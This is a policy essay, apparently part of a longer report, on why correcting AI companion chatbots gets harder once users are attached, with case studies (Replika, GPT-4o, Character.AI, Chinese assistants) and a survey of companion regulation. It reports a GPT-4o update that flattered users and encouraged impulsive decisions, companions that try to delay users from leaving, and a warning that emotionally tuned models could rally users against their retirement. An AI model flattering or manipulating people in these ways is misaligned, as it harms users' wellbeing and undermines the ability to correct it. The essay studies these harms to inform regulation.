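According to the Collingridge dilemma, a dangerous fault in a chatbot will be harder to fix after people have come to depend on the product. Since 2023, companies have changed or withdrawn several systems that users had bonded with. They usually did so within days or months, but many users grieved, and twice a company restored at least part of what it had removed.

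### Replika

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka, the company behind Replika, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. As De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, recount, Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". (Shevlin dates the removal to January, but the Italian order that prompted it came in February.)

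About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and many people took the change as a rejection. Some wrote that they were in crisis, and moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let everyone who had joined before February 1 return to their old companion, including erotic role-play.

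Newer users did not get this option. Luka could withhold the feature from them without disrupting an existing relationship, which illustrates why a limit may be less disruptive when it is set early. Even after the partial reversal, Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

### GPT-4o

OpenAI made the fastest correction. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

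The update had passed OpenAI's checks partly because people liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to reward the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. A small group of users tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and went with the users' response. A company that waits for customers to object may wait too long when customers enjoy the fault. The episode shows how fast a company can undo a software change, but it doesn't show how users react to losing something familiar, because they had only a few days to get used to the new behavior.

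OpenAI ran into this problem after it launched GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change mainly as an upgrade, though it also claimed that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Thousands of people protested. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying users had GPT-4o back within days.

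Attachment was only one of the reasons for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the campaign's hashtag, #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts are good evidence of the campaigners' reasons, but they came from only 381 accounts, so they are poor evidence of how ChatGPT's users felt in general.

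In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This limited GPT-4o's role in risky conversations without withdrawing it. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored the model because some users needed more time and preferred its warmth, that newer models now offered friendlier styles, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

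Campaigners disputed that figure as a measure of demand for GPT-4o, because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 by default and free users could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users reported in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In late February about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Versions of GPT-4o remained available to software developers.

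The second removal of GPT-4o may have lasted because users had six months to switch models, because the newer models had become warmer, or because most people had already stopped using it. If so, a company can make a late correction easier by phasing it in. But GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after its first removal, and if it endangered some users, as several lawsuits allege, the delay exposed them to that danger for longer.

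### Character.AI

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18 on November 25, 2025. The platform had come under pressure over children's safety, and Megan Garcia had sued it 13 months earlier over her son's death. The company has not announced a reversal, and a spokesperson confirmed the removal in June 2026, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). But age checks were weak, and some young people apparently got around the ban by giving a false age.

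In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), teenagers gave mixed accounts of age restrictions on companion chatbots. Some favored sensible limits and a ban on sexual material for younger users. But those who used a chatbot to cope with distress described a sudden, total restriction as losing that support, and wanted alternatives and time to adjust. One person left a platform over privacy concerns because it asked for a face scan.

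Some teenagers had already tried to quit on their own. The most common reason in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) was realizing how much they had lost by using the app. One had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of pursuing a real romance. Others drifted away after making friends or growing annoyed at the platform's censorship. A restriction might have helped these users. But people who post about quitting are probably unusual, and we don't know how many of the teenagers who lost access wanted to keep it.

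### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao

China's government published rules on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, including a ban on inducing emotional dependence. The rules took effect on July 15. By then, Tencent's Yuanbao (on June 30), ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, three of the country's main general-purpose assistants, had dropped the feature that let users create their own characters. Many had used it to make a partner, a friend or a copy of a dead relative.

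Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analyzed 89 posts about the change on the Chinese social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. They warn that the timing does not prove the rules caused the withdrawals. The rules did not require companies to withdraw in this way, and some users suspected that the companies wanted to drop an unprofitable service or push people toward a paid one.

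News of the Doubao and Qwen shutdowns came out in early July, less than two weeks before the final date. Doubao said users could still read their old conversations until October 15, while Qwen advised users to save theirs before the shutdown. Bloomberg, quoted by the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, found users writing that they cried every day or could not go on living.

Users coped differently in 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature based on interviews with people who lost AI lovers that summer. One woman paid to export 35,000 messages and rebuilt her companion in another app within days. The new version had lost its sense of time and could no longer remind her to go to bed, but she was happy to have it. A graduate student who had talked to her companion for 673 days could not transfer the conversations because another user had created the character. She tried to recreate it elsewhere,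 found that it rambled, and said goodbye. A third woman, who had just lost a relative, turned to her companion for comfort and found that it had been gone for three days.

Users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer websites. A month after the shutdown, the platforms had not replied publicly.

### How quickly companies acted

| Change | What prompted it | Time taken | Did the company reverse it? |
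|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play | Order from Italy's regulator | Under a month | Partly, seven weeks after the order |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering update | Users' reactions and its own monitoring | About 4 days | No |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o for good | Newer models, after a failed first removal | 190 days from the first removal | No |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Concerns about children's safety | 13 months from Garcia's lawsuit | Not by June 2026 |
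| Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao drop user-made characters | Probably new national rules | 81 to 96 days from publication | Not by mid-August 2026 |

The delays came much more from decisions than from engineering. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an old model for hundreds of millions of people. Changes to the software are therefore usually easy to reverse while one company runs the system and keeps earlier versions.

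The argument that attachment makes correction harder becomes much stronger if users have their own copies of the model. Some Chinese users tried to run their companions on home computers, where neither a company nor a regulator could easily switch them off. In July 2026 a group led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If OpenAI agreed, nobody could ever fully withdraw GPT-4o. Anyone worried about late correction should therefore pay particular attention to the release of weights for models that people are likely to love.

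### Attachment

The strongest evidence that attachment makes correction painful comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who compared posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after an update to each, 54,861 posts in all. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% when Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Many users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

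Such words are not a diagnosis, and people who post in these forums are probably more attached than most. The larger rise for Replika could reflect its focus on intimacy, or it could reflect the lack of warning, since OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and Replika had not announced its change. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Users may still feel the loss after moving their companion to another product. In the posts that Yuan and colleagues read, some users recognized their companion after a transfer, but others found that it had the right name and memories but the wrong manner. One said it was like losing a lover a second time. Some GPT-4o users had a similar problem because they could not separate their companion's character from the model. One user who had named a companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

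People who grieve for an AI may also get little sympathy. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that others do not accept as legitimate. The mother of one of the Chinese interviewees thought her daughter was delusional. Some protesters denied being emotionally dependent and said they were defending their digital property, so public posts may understate attachment as well as exaggerate it.

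In Zhang and colleagues' year-long study of Character.AI users, about three-quarters of the people who answered both surveys were still using the app. Because most of the original group never answered the second survey, the true share could be anywhere from 28%, if all the non-respondents had quit, to 91%, if none had. Even at the middle of that range, a company that waited a year to fix a fault would still risk upsetting many of the same users. However, people also keep using products they merely find entertaining, so continued use doesn't prove attachment. Most of the people Guingrich and Graziano assigned to use Replika had stopped within four weeks of the trial's end, which suggests that strong attachment is more common among people who seek out a companion.

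Companies can make a model's withdrawal less painful, though perhaps not by as much as they hope. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, in Lai's analysis, about half of the posts that described the loss of GPT-4o as forced on users also demanded rights, such as a choice of models, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The share that expressed grief stayed between 13% and 17% either way. The sample was small, but it suggests that offering a choice would reduce protest more than grief.

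### Business and politics

A company will find it harder to give up a feature that its income depends on. The Chinese withdrawals offer a rough comparison. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao are general assistants, so their owners could drop companions and keep most of the product. The dedicated companion apps Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao stayed open and added or announced protections such as limits for minors. Doubao's notice directed people who wanted to create new characters to Maoxiang, which ByteDance also owns. Some users therefore moved from an assistant with a companion feature to an app built for companionship, which may not have reduced their dependence.

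This pattern is consistent with business entrenchment, but the dedicated apps may also have had better safeguards. Users argued over this point. OpenAI's case is clearer in one respect, because the company went ahead with the final removal of GPT-4o even though some customers canceled their subscriptions (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*). A company whose customers had all come for one beloved companion would have had far more to lose.

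Attached users can also become a political force. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. So far their influence looks modest. The #Keep4o campaign succeeded once, when the model was still widely used, and failed six months later.

In American politics, delay has strengthened supporters of regulation as well as the interest groups that Collingridge predicted would obstruct late control. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposes a Senate bill to keep AI companions away from minors, arguing that its definition of a chatbot could also block tutoring programs. The bill passed a committee unanimously in April 2026 but was still waiting for a full Senate vote in June. Tulfo and Liu count 464 state bills on chatbot safeguards and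 AI in health care since 2025, and say that lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt them. Lawmakers may have found it easier to act once there were known victims than when the harm was hypothetical.

### The case for reacting

A skeptic can reasonably read these cases as evidence that waiting works. Companies or regulators found specific faults, and the companies changed their products. OpenAI could add a test for flattery because it had seen a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings flatter people. Nobody had to predict that in 2020, and a rule written then might have targeted something else.

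The users' grief also supports the skeptic because it is a harm caused by intervening, and it should be counted alongside the harm that companions do. Luka's response to a concern about minors in Italy hurt adults around the world. The third Chinese interviewee lost her companion at one of the worst moments of her life, whatever good the policy did for others.

Advocates of early action can answer that people would not have grieved for a feature they had never had. That is true, but those people would also have gone without whatever comfort the feature gave them, and nobody would have noticed. Grief shows how attached people were, but not whether the attachment was bad for them. A person may mourn a companion that was isolating them, or one that was helping them recover from a divorce.

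The table measures delay only from when somebody notices a problem, so a fast correction is also less reassuring than it looks. The four-day correction concerned a change that millions of people could see at once. A companion that slowly drew its users away from their friends would cause no such alarm. Garcia's son had died months before she sued, so the 13 months between her lawsuit and Character.AI's action understate the delay.

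### A fairer test

None of these cases compares early with late action on the same product, so they can't show how much harder a late correction is. In the cost rule, b is the burden of correcting late and f is the share of the harm that a late correction prevents. The posts and interviews give some evidence about b but almost none about f, because they do not show whether people became less lonely, less dependent or safer after a companion changed. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* reports that Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group called the Human Line Project, expected some people to grieve for GPT-4o and hoped that its removal would reduce harm. Researchers could test whether it did by following former users for a year.

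Researchers could also compare people who had used a companion for different lengths of time when the company changed it. If people who had used it for two years were much more distressed than people who had used it for a week, that would support acting early. The comparison would still be biased, because people who stay for two years are the ones who liked the companion most. A company could get a better answer by introducing a new feature to randomly chosen groups at different times. If it later had to withdraw the feature, it could do so for everyone on the same day. The groups would then be equally inclined to become attached but would have had different amounts of time to do so.

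## Whether useful rules can be written in advance

Acting early achieves little if the rule targets the wrong thing, and skeptics argue that lawmakers know too little about future AI companions to write useful rules. But several governments have passed or proposed rules that cover companions, and these rules give some idea of what lawmakers can specify now and what they are likely to get wrong.

### China's interim measures

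China has the most detailed rules in force. They apply to services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction", according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The full text, available in Japanese translation as シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), exempts customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools only if they involve no such interaction. A work assistant that comforted the same person every night could therefore lose its exemption.

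Officials added the word "ongoing" to narrow the definition before it took effect. The draft of December 2025 covered emotional interaction of any kind, and a commentary by two lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, suggested that the term might need clarifying. Read literally, the draft could have included a bank's chatbot apologizing to an angry customer.

Some of the duties are easy to check. For example, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. A regulator could check this by repeating the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues every year, whatever model the apps ran on. One app in that audit never tried to delay its users, so companies can comply.

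The duties concerning emotional dependence are vaguer. Companies may not aim to replace users' social contacts or make users dependent. A company that finds signs of excessive dependence in a user must show a pop-up or similar notice that the replies come from AI. The measures do not define those signs, so one company might warn every daily user while another warns almost nobody. Companies must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

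Minors get more protection. Companies may not offer them a virtual partner or virtual relative, and children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other companion. Services must also have a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must let parents block particular characters and limit spending.

A company must assess its service's safety before launch, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and when new technology changes it significantly. The highest fine, for harm to someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. A hypothetical app with 100,000 users each paying 20 yuan a month would earn that much in three days. The authorities can also shut a service down, which companies probably fear more.

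Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures define their main concepts poorly, leave it unclear which companies they bind, and classify vulnerable users too crudely. They want regulators to consider a user's mental state. The duty to intervene in a crisis already covers everyone, but the additional protections go to the young and the old. A 35-year-old with severe depression may need them more.

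### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) is a bipartisan bill to ban AI companions for anyone under 18. As introduced, it defined a companion partly by its maker's intentions, as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Judiciary Committee replaced this definition before approving the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, a vote described in Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

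The new text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines companion chatbots by what they do. To qualify, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also respond to the user's emotional disclosures, show persistent affection, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

This change matters for general assistants because OpenAI could say that it never designed ChatGPT to be a friend, but it would have more trouble denying that ChatGPT responds when people confide in it. The new definition might also be too broad. If a student told a homework helper that she was panicking about an exam and it replied kindly, a court would have to decide whether it was simulating emotional interaction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, finds the definition narrower than the old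 one but unclear in borderline cases.

The bill could also repeat a mistake from earlier shutdowns. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Teenagers would lose their companions overnight, and some have described this kind of sudden restriction as a loss of support. The bill allows 180 days between enactment and that date, but does not require companies to prepare users during that time.

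In June the GUARD Act was waiting for a vote by the full Senate, with no date set. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if both chambers haven't passed it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In June the House also passed a competing package on children's online safety, which two leading senators called "dead on arrival", according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*.

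In August a Senate committee advanced two more chatbot bills (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, 2026). One would establish parental controls. The other would stop chatbots from using a minor's personal information after 30 days unless a parent agreed to a longer period. Under the original version, the Federal Trade Commission would have set the limit, but the committee wrote the number into the bill. That makes the rule clearer but harder to correct, because changing it would take another act of Congress, whereas a regulator can revise a limit as evidence comes in.

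### California and other states

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first state law on AI companions with specific protections for minors. As enacted, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions.

Suppose a 15-year-old in California spends an evening talking to an AI boyfriend. If the company knows her age, California law requires it to tell her that she is talking to an AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from her. If she writes that she wants to die, the company must have a procedure for responding and refer her to a crisis service. The law still allows her to have an AI boyfriend, whereas China's measures would forbid that kind of character and the GUARD Act would bar her from the app.

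The contrast partly fits the findings of *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares China's draft with laws in California and New York. It finds that the American laws leave the relationship with the AI to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. The GUARD Act shows that American lawmakers do not always leave the choice to users, at least for children.

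The 464 state bills that Tulfo and Liu reported in June 2026 came from 49 states and the District of Columbia, and more than half of those states have enacted at least one. The total overstates activity on AI companions because it includes bills on AI in health care. Ambrose counted nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots.

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that chatbot bills in at least ten states shared similar language, and that those in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243. Copying reduces conflict between state laws, but it also spreads any mistake in the original.

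### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has no chapter on companions, but some of its general provisions apply to them. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI that distorts people's behavior by manipulating or deceiving them, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's timetable set August 2, 2026, as the date to start requiring companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

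The requirement of significant harm makes the ban difficult to apply to everyday tactics. A court might consider it manipulative for an AI companion to promise "one more thing" whenever its user says goodbye, but it would probably want evidence of how this affects users after a year, and nobody has that evidence yet.

The Act's separate rules on emotion recognition show how a technical definition can leave a gap. They cover systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. They could apply to a companion that detects sadness in a user's voice but would not apply to one that infers it from typed messages, even though most conversations with companions take place in writing.

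### Rules that do not depend on social skill

| Rule | What brings a product under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Ongoing emotional interaction | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Emotional or affectionate behavior, or a persona | Awaiting a Senate vote as of June 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Being able to meet a user's social needs | In force since January 1, 2026 |
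| EU ban on manipulation | Manipulation or exploitation that risks significant harm | In force since February 2, 2025 |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how well a system understands people. Even ELIZA might meet the GUARD Act's definition, because it responded when people said they were unhappy, and a companion with perfect social skill would meet it too. Lawmakers therefore would not have to rewrite the definition each time models improved, which answers part of the skeptics' objection.

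Rules for AI that acts like a friend may miss the harms most likely to grow with social skill, because a system could manipulate people without acting that way. For example, a shopping assistant could read its customers' moods expertly and wait until they feel low before recommending something expensive. If it expressed no affection and had no persona, the GUARD Act and China's measures might not cover it. The EU's ban could, if the harm were significant enough. For such harms, lawmakers may need a rule based on ability, such as a persuasion test that a model has to take before release.

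Most of the rules also followed harm instead of anticipating it. Parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after long use of chatbots attended the committee's vote on the GUARD Act. Steve Padilla, the California state senator who introduced SB 243, told Tulfo and Liu that the issue felt personal after the death of Adam Raine, though he also wanted to get ahead of the technology "before it's too late". 贾 and 龙 cite media reports that extreme incidents hastened the Chinese government's work.

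When the EU drafted its AI Act, it was easier to say in advance what AI should not do to people than what kinds of AI there would be. The European Commission proposed bans on manipulation and exploitation in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final Act kept them with changes to their wording. But the proposal sorted most other AI by its intended purpose, which does not work well for a model with thousands of uses, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

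This record is encouraging for people who want to act on known harms before companions become more capable, but it gives them less reason to think lawmakers can identify a harm nobody has suffered yet.

### Exemptions

A sound definition can still fail if companies obtain exemptions from it. NPR reports that Colorado's new chatbot law excludes 12 categories, including products designed mainly for developers or researchers, products marketed for business productivity, and chatbots inside search engines. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could argue that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot are exempt because of their original audience, and that Google could use the search exemption for Gemini.

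Courts might reject those arguments. If courts accepted them, the law would not cover the general assistants that most people use, a gap that Shevlin warned narrow rules could leave.

The Colorado law also requires companies to take "technically feasible" measures to stop chatbots from producing sexual content for users they know to be minors, or statements that simulate emotional dependence. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represents families suing AI companies, objects that the companies themselves will decide what is feasible.

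A person with knowledge of the bill told NPR that Google had worked on it with a Colorado nonprofit. A Republican legislator said that a Google lobbyist had been "shopping" the bill and had asked the legislator to sponsor it. Both spoke anonymously, so readers cannot easily check their accounts. Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, says the exemptions are necessary for ordinary commercial uses, such as insurance or learning how to fix a car.

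Camacho has a point, since few people want to prove their age before asking about a carburetor. But lawmakers can protect such uses without exempting whole products. China's measures exempt a work assistant only while it avoids ongoing emotional interaction, so the exemption depends on what the product does rather than how the company markets it.

### Age checks and lost benefits

A ban for minors requires companies to find out who is a minor. EFF objects that the GUARD Act's verification methods all link users to their real identities, and that millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank. Others may avoid these services to protect their privacy. That concern is especially serious for companions, because people tell them things they would not want linked to their names.

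The committee's amendments address some of the criticism. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, EFF had warned that the original bill could require age checks even for search engines that use AI. The amended bill requires checks only for companions. It also requires companies to collect as little data as they can, keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and never sell it. These limits reduce the risk, but a company can still lose the data it holds.

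Ambrose prefers a "child flag" that parents would switch on in a device's settings and that apps would have to check. Adults would not have to prove anything. But the flag protects only children whose parents turn it on, and children whose parents pay little attention may be more likely to rely on a companion.

Lawmakers can avoid this trade-off for some harms by writing rules that protect everyone. A company does not need to know its users' ages to stop its AI companion from pleading with them when they say goodbye.

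ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) also objects that a blanket ban ignores the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and that the bill would leave conflicting state laws in place. ITIF would rather give parents better controls and more information about what companions discuss with children.

The first objection is a good one. A shy 16-year-old might use a companion to practice asking someone to a dance, and a total ban would prevent that along with the harmful uses. China's measures come closer to meeting it because they ban virtual partners and relatives but allow other companions, with parental consent for younger children.

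Conflicting state laws impose costs, especially on small companies, but they could also produce evidence. If one state banned AI companions for minors and a similar state required only parental controls, researchers could compare how teenagers fared. The comparison would not work if companies applied the strictest state's rules everywhere.

### Reminders

Lawmakers like reminders because they cost little and let users carry on, but there is little evidence that they reduce dependence. Manoli and colleagues found that people can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is human, so a notice that they are talking to a machine may only repeat what they already know.

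Reminders triggered by long sessions can also miss the people they are meant for. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night spends more than 240 hours a year with it and never sees China's two-hour reminder. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people who talked for only five to ten minutes a day showed a pattern resembling dependence.

The committee removed the GUARD Act's requirement for a reminder every 30 minutes and kept the one for a notice at the start of each conversation. Ambrose advises lawmakers against both warning labels and time limits. Still, a reminder might help a young child, or an adult who is starting to believe that the companion is conscious. Companies could test this by showing reminders to a random half of their users, and lawmakers could let a reminder requirement expire if the reminders made no difference.

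### What a staged rule would contain

China's measures already contain some parts of a staged rule. Companies' safety assessments must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, and provincial officials review the reports every year. But the numerical thresholds are based on the number of users rather than on harm. An app that reaches 1 million registered users must be assessed even if it benefits them, and the measures don't define how much dependence is too much.

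A rule about emotional dependence could set that limit in advance. Suppose companies want companions to message users first, for example to say that they miss them. A staged rule might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of users who have tried and failed to cut down, and who see friends or family less than they did six months ago |
| Threshold | At least 1.5 percentage points higher among users who get the messages |
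| Response | No messages for new users unless they ask for them, and a three-month phase-out for everyone else |
| Review date | The rule expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it |

Independent researchers would collect the data, and the company would switch off the messages for a randomly chosen group to allow a fair comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* uses a similar comparison, based on whether people are worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed companion.

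The threshold has to be low enough to detect a real problem and high enough to avoid false alarms. Suppose the messages raise the share of dependent users from 5% to 7%, and 3,000 people in each group answer the survey. The measured difference would reach a threshold of 1.5 points about four times in five. If the messages had no effect, it would reach that threshold less than once in 200 surveys.

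If 63% of participants dropped out, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, researchers would have to start with about 8,100 people in each group. An app with 100,000 monthly users could supply that many. Small apps would have too few users, so regulators might have to combine results from several that offered the same feature.

The response should take account of people who have already become attached, so existing users would get three months and new users would not get the messages by default. If a company refused researchers access, the regulator could treat the threshold as met. Otherwise the company would benefit from preventing any measurement. This follows Orben and Matias's suggestion that regulators should need less evidence against a company that obstructs research.

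AI can change a lot in three years, so a major change to the product should bring the review forward. In China, such a change already triggers a new safety assessment. 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that Fan Kefeng, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, also wants the government to keep updating its rules as new risks appear. The review should also be able to loosen the rule. If two surveys in a row found almost no difference between the groups, companies could send the messages freely.

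Companies could still get around such a rule by replacing the messages with another feature that encourages just as much dependence. Researchers would have to track dependence on the whole product as well as on the messages. Six months may also be too short to detect a slow loss of friends, so some participants should stay in the study longer.

A staged rule would be the wrong way to deal with replies that encourage suicide. Such replies are clearly dangerous even without survey evidence, and companies can test for them before release.
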